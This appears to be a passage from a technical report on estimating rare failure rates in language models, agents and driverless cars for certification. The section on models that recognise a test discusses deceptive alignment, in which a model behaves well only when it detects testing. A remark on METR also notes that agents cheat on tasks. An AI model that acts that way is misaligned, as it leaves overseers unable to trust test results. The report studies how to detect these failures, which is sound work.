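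A second pilot can take over in an emergency, but the two pilots also check each other's actions and help each other stay alert. They correct many mistakes before anyone has reason to record them. Without a count of those mistakes, a certifier cannot say how many an automatic system would have to catch.

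## Rare failures in language models and other learned systems

Knowing that a maker followed a disciplined process is little help in predicting how often a neural network will fail, so a certifier of learned software has to rely more on tests. Developers test language models constantly, but most published results are average scores on a fixed set of questions, which are little help in judging whether a system can safely work alone. Amodei gave no failure rate even when he claimed that frontier models are too unreliable for autonomous weapons.

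### Why an average score says little

Suppose two models each answer 97% of questions correctly. One always fails on the same three questions in every 100, while the other has a 3% chance of failing on any question. If testers ask every question four times, the consistent model answers correctly all four times on 97% of the questions, but the erratic model does so on only 89%. Users can learn where the consistent model fails and avoid using it in those cases, which they can't do with the erratic one.

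Researchers at Google built a benchmark to study this problem. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families of four, in which the wording, objects or layout vary (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*). The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try, but averaged 86% when they had to be right across repeated tries and variants. GPT-6.2 Astra did best on this stricter measure, at 92.4%.

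These five models could solve every family at least some of the time, so their failures came from inconsistency more than inability. Visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers, and more reasoning time helped much less on visual perception than on text.

The 86% does not estimate how often these models fail in ordinary use, because the researchers kept a starting question only if at least one of five earlier models had got it wrong in four tries. This makes the exam harder for AI than a random set of easy questions. By the rule of three, even a perfect score on all 136 families would show only that a model fails on fewer than 2.2% of such families.

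A test also can't verify a failure rate of one in 1,000 if more than one in 1,000 of the answers in its key are wrong. In one widely used test of customer-service agents, 24 of the 50 airline tasks contained errors.

### Consistency in AI agents

An AI agent carries out tasks by using tools such as web browsers and databases, so its mistakes can have direct effects. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents based on 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They used 165 general-assistant tasks and the 26 airline tasks that contained no errors. They ran each task five times, reworded the instructions, changed data formats and deliberately made tools fail. They also asked each agent how confident it was in its work.

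They calculated twelve measures of consistency, robustness, predictability and safety from the results. They measured consistency of outcomes as (2*s* − 1)², where *s* is the share of runs in which an agent succeeded at a task. An agent that succeeds in all five runs scores 1, and one that succeeds in four scores 0.36. An agent that always fails also scores 1, so a certifier would need to look at accuracy too.

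Overall reliability improved only slightly over 24 months of releases, with moderate gains on customer service and almost none on the general tasks. Most agents handled broken tools well, but many still failed when the researchers reworded an instruction. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The newest models broke rules much less often, and the most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount. Rabanser and colleagues excluded safety from their overall score because averaging could hide a rare catastrophe.

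The study used only two benchmarks and relied on a language model to spot rule violations. It was also too small to measure rare failures. Even if an agent had completed all 130 airline runs without a violation, and the runs were independent, the upper confidence bound on its violation rate would be 2.3%. The study's newest models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, are no longer the best available, but the results of Humanity's First Exam suggest that their successors are still inconsistent.

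### How errors add up over a long task

If an agent has to get every step right, and errors are independent, its chance of completing a task of *n* steps is its success rate per step raised to the power *n*. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* points out that an agent with a 95% success rate per step completes only 36% of 20-step tasks.

| Success rate per step | 20 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
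| 95% | 36% | 0.6% | Practically zero |
| 99% | 82% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 98% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.8% | 99% | 90% |

An agent that notices its mistakes can do much better. If it makes an error on 5% of steps but repairs nine out of ten of those errors, 99.5% of steps end up correct, and it completes about 90% of 20-step tasks.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures how agents' success rates fall as tasks get longer. Its testers record how long each task takes a skilled person, then fit a curve that predicts an agent's chance of success from that time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the *50% time horizon* as the task length at which the agent should succeed half the time. The 80% horizon is the length at which it should succeed 80% of the time. Metavert took these figures, with 95% intervals, from METR's data file in October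 2026.

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 5.7 hours (3.1 to 12.8) | 54 minutes (24 to 109) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.4 hours (3.9 to 11.6) | 90 minutes (52 to 159) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12.0 hours (5.3 to 60.6) | 70 minutes (27 to 170) |
| Claude Mythos Preview, early version | 17.4 hours (8.5 to 55.1) | 3.1 hours (1.6 to 6.7) |

All four models date from February to April 2026. In METR's trend, the horizon doubles about every 129 days, so today's best models probably have longer horizons. The models' ranking also depends on the success rate. Claude Opus 4.6 has almost twice the 50% horizon of Gemini 3.1 Pro but a shorter 80% horizon, though the intervals are wide enough that this could be chance.

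In the table, the 50% horizon is four to ten times as long as the 80% horizon. It would be only about three times as long if agents had the same chance of failing in every minute of work. One likely reason for the larger ratio is that tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. On tasks that take people about two hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on around a third, always failed on another third and was inconsistent on the rest.

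The longest time horizons are especially uncertain. METR calls its measurements above 16 hours unreliable, and Cotra (2026) notes in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that testers often had to guess how long the longest tasks take people. Agents also cheat, and Metavert reports that METR could not settle on a figure for GPT-5.6 Sol, whose 50% horizon was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success.

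METR does not publish a 99% horizon, because measuring one would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. Extending its curve for Claude Mythos Preview to 99% success gives a task length of about three and a half minutes. Assuming instead a constant chance of failure per minute, set to match the 80% horizon, gives about eight minutes. Neither estimate is very reliable. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks that take people 2 minutes are nearly as hard for AI as tasks that take people 30 minutes, so METR's standard curve fits poorly in this range.

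METR's tasks are also tidier than most real work. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR published results for longer and more open-ended tasks in November 2026, and found that models were weaker where success required judgement. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares 80% horizons extrapolated from METR's data with figures that OpenAI and Google published about work inside their companies. The extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. A certifier should therefore measure success on the work the agent will do.

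### Forecasting from the riskiest queries

Popular language models answer billions of queries a day. A failure that occurs once in a million queries would happen thousands of times a day, but a test of 1,000 queries would have only a 0.1% chance of finding it. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to predict such failures from small tests in which nothing goes wrong.

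A language model usually chooses its words partly at random, so the same query can produce a safe answer 9,999 times and a dangerous one the next time. Jones and colleagues call the chance of a dangerous answer the query's *elicitation probability*. Their method has four steps:

1. Collect a few hundred or thousand queries of the kind expected in real use.
2. Estimate each query's elicitation probability, either by sampling many answers or by calculating how likely the model is to write a particular harmful sentence.
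3. Take the ten riskiest queries and plot −ln(−ln *p*), where *p* is the elicitation probability, against the logarithm of how rare such a risky query is.
4. Fit a straight line and extend it to the number of queries expected in real use.

Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics concerned with the largest values in a sample, gives a reason to expect a straight line. Suppose the riskiest query in 100 has a one-in-a-million chance of producing a dangerous answer (10⁻⁶), and the riskiest in 1,000 has a one-in-10,000 chance (10⁻⁴). The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4 in size. The method assumes it will shrink by another third with each further tenfold increase in queries.

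| Number of queries | Chance that the riskiest one produces a dangerous answer | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 | Test |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | Test |
| 10,000 | About 1 in 460 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | About 1 in 60 | Forecast |
| 1,000,000 | About 1 in 15 | Forecast |

A model can also be dangerous when no single query is especially risky. If each of 100,000 queries has a one-in-100,000 chance of producing a dangerous answer, the chance of at least one such answer is 63%. Jones and colleagues also forecast this combined risk.

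They tested the method on Anthropic models from 2024, using requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they forecast the riskiest of 90,000 queries from only 900, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the query-set sizes and models they tried, 72% were that close. About a third of the forecasts were too low, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the queries. A certifier could use such forecasts to decide what to test further, but forecasts that can be off by a factor of ten are not accurate enough to show that a model meets a strict threshold.

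The method assumes that real queries come from the same source as the test queries and that the ten riskiest test queries already follow the straight line. A different test set can give a noticeably different forecast. Jones and colleagues never forecast for more than about 1,000 times as many queries as they tested, because checking a forecast for billions of queries would have cost too much.

Sampling enough answers to estimate a tiny elicitation probability also takes a lot of compute. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) describes a method that Angell and colleagues published in 2026 to reduce the compute needed. The method alters the model's internal activity to make harmful answers more common, samples from the altered model, and then corrects for the change, a step called reweighting.

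### Testing rare cases more often

*Importance sampling* means testing dangerous cases more often than they occur in real use, then giving each failure less weight to compensate. If a case *x* has probability *p*(*x*) in real use and *q*(*x*) in the test, a failure on it has weight *p*(*x*)/*q*(*x*).

Suppose one in 10,000 requests to a payment assistant mixes two currencies, and the assistant fails on half of those requests and no others. Its failure rate is one in 20,000, so a test of 1,000 random requests would probably show no failures. If testers instead made half of the 1,000 requests mixed-currency, they would see about 250 failures. Mixed-currency requests are 5,000 times as common in this test as in real use, so each failure counts as 1/5,000 of a failure. The weighted total is 0.05 failures per 1,000 requests, which matches the true rate of one in 20,000.

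Now suppose the assistant also fails on one ordinary request in 5,000, for a reason nobody suspects. Its true failure rate is then about one in 4,000. There is a 90% chance that none of the 500 ordinary requests in the test will reveal the problem, which leaves the estimate at one in 20,000. If one of them does fail, the failure counts double, because ordinary requests are half as common in the test as in real use, and the estimate rises to about one in 500. Importance sampling gives the right answer on average over many tests, but a single test will usually make this assistant look five times as reliable as it is.

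Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, used importance sampling to estimate how often random text would make very small language models produce a particular next word or word fragment. They measured the true probabilities, which were between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, by running about 4.3 billion random inputs through each model. The estimation methods were allowed only 65,536 runs, too few for random sampling to find most of these outputs even once.

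The importance sampling methods used the model's gradients, which show how changing each word of the input would make the rare output more likely. One method changed each word's probability separately and did better on the smaller models. The other moved between possible inputs by changing one word at a time, so it could find words that matter in combination, and did better on the larger models.

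### Modelling the network's internal activity

Importance sampling doesn't work if the search never finds an input that causes the failure. Wu and Hilton therefore also tried to estimate the probability from the model's *activations*, the numbers that a network computes between its input and its output. They ran random inputs through the model and recorded the activations just before the output. They split each record into two parts, one of which lies along a direction that pushes the model towards the rare output. They combined every first part with every second part, which turned 65,536 records into 4.3 billion artificial ones, and counted how many of these would produce the output.

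This method works well only if the two parts are independent. Wu and Hilton chose parts that are uncorrelated, which is a weaker condition. In their tests, the method was more accurate than random sampling but less accurate than importance sampling.

They remain interested in activations because some failures may be impossible to find by searching. They give the example of a model that computes a cryptographic hash, a scrambled code made from the input. Nobody could find an input that produces a given code, but the probability of that code is easy to calculate by treating the codes as random.

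Parulekar and Liu repeated the comparison under more realistic conditions. Wu and Hilton had adjusted every method's estimates using the true probabilities, which a real tester would not have. Without that adjustment, importance sampling often found none of the rarest outputs and estimated their probability as zero, while the activation method tended to overestimate it. Parulekar and Liu's own method also uses activations but breaks the rare event into a series of more common ones. For example, an event with a probability of one in a billion can be split into nine stages, each passed by one in ten of the cases that reach it. The method keeps the cases that get furthest, makes varied copies of them and continues from there.

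Their estimates were less biased than those of the older activation method but more scattered, and some were far too low. Which method is better depends on how much harm each kind of error does. For a catastrophic failure, a certifier should probably prefer the method that overestimates, because a false alarm does less harm than a missed danger.

The results from Wu and Hilton and from Parulekar and Liu so far cover models with one to four layers and a single word of output, whereas a frontier agent may take hundreds of actions before it does harm. Parulekar and Liu cite 2026 work in which Dorman and colleagues estimate the chances of rare complete texts, which is closer to what a certifier needs.

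### Making simulated traffic more dangerous

Engineers who test driverless cars already apply reweighting to whole sequences of actions. Early versions handled simple situations, such as another car changing lanes. *Test Against High-Dimensional Uncertainties* (2022) explains that a good test distribution has to cover the most likely example of each kind of danger. Otherwise it misses some failures completely, as in the payment assistant example.

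Ordinary traffic involves many vehicles over many seconds, and almost nothing in it is dangerous, so a learning program gets very few useful examples. Feng and colleagues (2023), in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, dealt with this as follows:

1. They built simulated traffic from records of real driving.
2. They removed the moments with no safety risk from the training data and joined up the rest.
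3. They used this condensed data to train the simulated vehicles to make dangerous moves, such as cutting in, when these were most likely to test the car.
4. They weighted each crash by how likely its sequence of moves was in normal traffic, compared with the test.

If a cut-in happens in one in 10,000 normal encounters but one in ten test encounters, a crash that follows it counts as 1/1,000 of a crash. If the crash needs two cut-ins, the weights multiply and it counts as 1/1,000,000 of a crash.

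Feng and colleagues tried this with a real automated car on test tracks, feeding it simulated vehicles as if they were on the road. They measured the crash rate 1,000 to 100,000 times faster than normal driving would. That speed-up would cut RAND's 275 million miles to between 2,750 and 275,000. *Adaptive Testing Environment Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2024) uses the same kind of training to create tests that adapt to the car. *A Risk-Field Enhanced Closed-Loop Digital Twin Framework for Autonomous Driving Safety Validation* (2026) adds a continuous measure of danger, so that a learning program gets feedback even when nothing crashes.

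The speed-up applies only to dangers in the simulation. If real drivers cut in twice as often as drivers in the simulated normal traffic, the estimated rate of those crashes will be about half the true rate. The estimate will also miss crashes that start with something the simulation leaves out, such as a ladder falling off a truck. The method therefore suits a certifier who already has good records of normal traffic, but no comparable records exist for most uses of language models.

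### Changing inputs, attackers and identical copies

All these methods estimate a failure rate for a particular operational profile. If the payment company starts serving tourists, mixed-currency requests might rise from one in 10,000 to one in 100. The assistant would still fail on half of them, so these failures would rise from one in 20,000 requests to one in 200 with no change to the software. Testers who recorded a failure rate for each kind of request can recalculate the overall rate in minutes. They cannot do this for kinds of request that nobody tested, and Jones and colleagues note that people may use models in new settings as capabilities change.

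Attackers look for failures on purpose. An input that makes a model fail might turn up once in a billion random queries, but once somebody posts it online, anyone can use it. An attacker can also keep trying. A query with a 1% chance of producing a dangerous answer has a 63% chance of producing at least one in 100 attempts. The time and skill that expert testers need to break a system are therefore a better measure of its resistance to attackers than its average failure rate.

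Identical copies of a model can fail at the same time. Suppose that 10,000 hospitals use the same model, and each copy fails once in 10,000 days on average. If the failures are independent, about one hospital a day has a problem, and staff can deal with it. If the failures all have the same cause, such as an unusual date, every hospital has a problem on the same day, about once every 27 years. The average failure rate is the same in both cases, so either both meet a threshold based on that rate or neither does.

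Updates create new failures while removing old ones. If a new version fixes 3% of tasks and breaks another 1%, its average score rises by two points, but some work that users had safely delegated now goes wrong. Testers can detect this by running the old and new versions on the same tasks and counting the new failures separately. Rabanser and colleagues recommend repeating tests even when the model stays the same, because the websites and databases that an agent uses also change.

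### Models that recognise a test

The statistics in this report assume that a system handles a case the same way in testing as in real use, but a language model may be able to distinguish the two. Wu and Hilton discuss the possibility of *deceptive alignment*, in which a model uses clues to detect whether it is in training or in real use and behaves well only in training. Even a million tests without a failure would provide almost no evidence about how such a model behaves outside tests.

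One proposal is to choose a distribution of inputs wide enough to give at least a tiny probability to anything the model could encounter in real use, then estimate the probability of a catastrophic action over that distribution. Catastrophe would have to be defined so strictly that the model could not meet the definition by accident. Importance sampling would still have to find an input that the model classifies as real use rather than a test. Modelling activations might avoid this search, which is a good reason to develop the method, but nobody has shown that it works on a frontier model.

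A certifier can also check a random sample of real work. If a model misbehaves in one real task in 1,000, reviewing 3,000 tasks gives a 95% chance of catching at least one case, provided the reviewers recognise it and the model cannot tell which tasks they will review. This evidence is available only once the model is in use, so it suits permission granted in stages.

### Systems that abstain when unsure

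A system that fails too often across all cases may still meet a threshold on the cases it answers. Suppose a model makes 200 mistakes in 10,000 cases, a rate of 2%, and the threshold is 0.5%. If the 2,000 cases with the lowest confidence scores go to a person instead, and these include 180 of the mistakes, the model makes 20 mistakes in the remaining 8,000. Its failure rate on those cases is 0.25%, with an upper confidence bound of 0.36%, so it meets the threshold.

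Using a model's confidence to decide which cases to pass on depends on whether that confidence separates its mistakes from its correct answers, which researchers call *discrimination*. Good *calibration*, meaning that the model is right 98% of the time when it reports 98% confidence, is not enough. A model that reports 98% confidence in every case and is wrong in 2% of them is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence can't be used to choose which cases to pass on. Rabanser and colleagues found that calibration had improved noticeably in recent models. Discrimination had generally improved on customer-service tasks, but not on general-assistant tasks, where some of the newest models were worse than older ones.

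Abstention can also help with long tasks. An agent that gets 99% of steps right completes 37% of 100-step tasks. If it asks for help on nine out of ten of the steps it would get wrong, and also on 5% of the others, it completes about 90% of the tasks, assuming the help is always right. It would interrupt someone about six times per task. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how long each answer takes.

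Very strict thresholds are much harder to reach this way. To get from a 2% failure rate to one in a million, the model would have to decline to answer 99.995% of the cases it would get wrong, and the remaining mistakes would be those it was most confident about. Testers would also need about three million answered cases without a mistake to confirm the result. Unfamiliar inputs add to the difficulty, because a model can be confidently wrong about something unlike anything in its training data.

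Mistakes on the cases that the model passes to people still count towards the total harm. If people make mistakes on 5% of the 2,000 difficult cases, they add 100 mistakes to the model's 20, for an overall rate of 1.2% across all 10,000 cases. If people working alone would have made mistakes on 1% of all cases, the combination does slightly worse, even though the model met its threshold. A certifier should therefore set one limit for the cases the model answers and another for the whole process. It should also fix the confidence cut-off before the final test, so that the developer cannot choose the one that gives the best result.

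Abstaining also requires a safe alternative and enough time to use it. Doctronic's software can pass a renewal to a doctor, who can deal with it later that day. A driverless car that becomes unsure at 60 miles per hour has to keep driving until it finds somewhere safe to stop, and a missile defence system that abstains may let the missile through.
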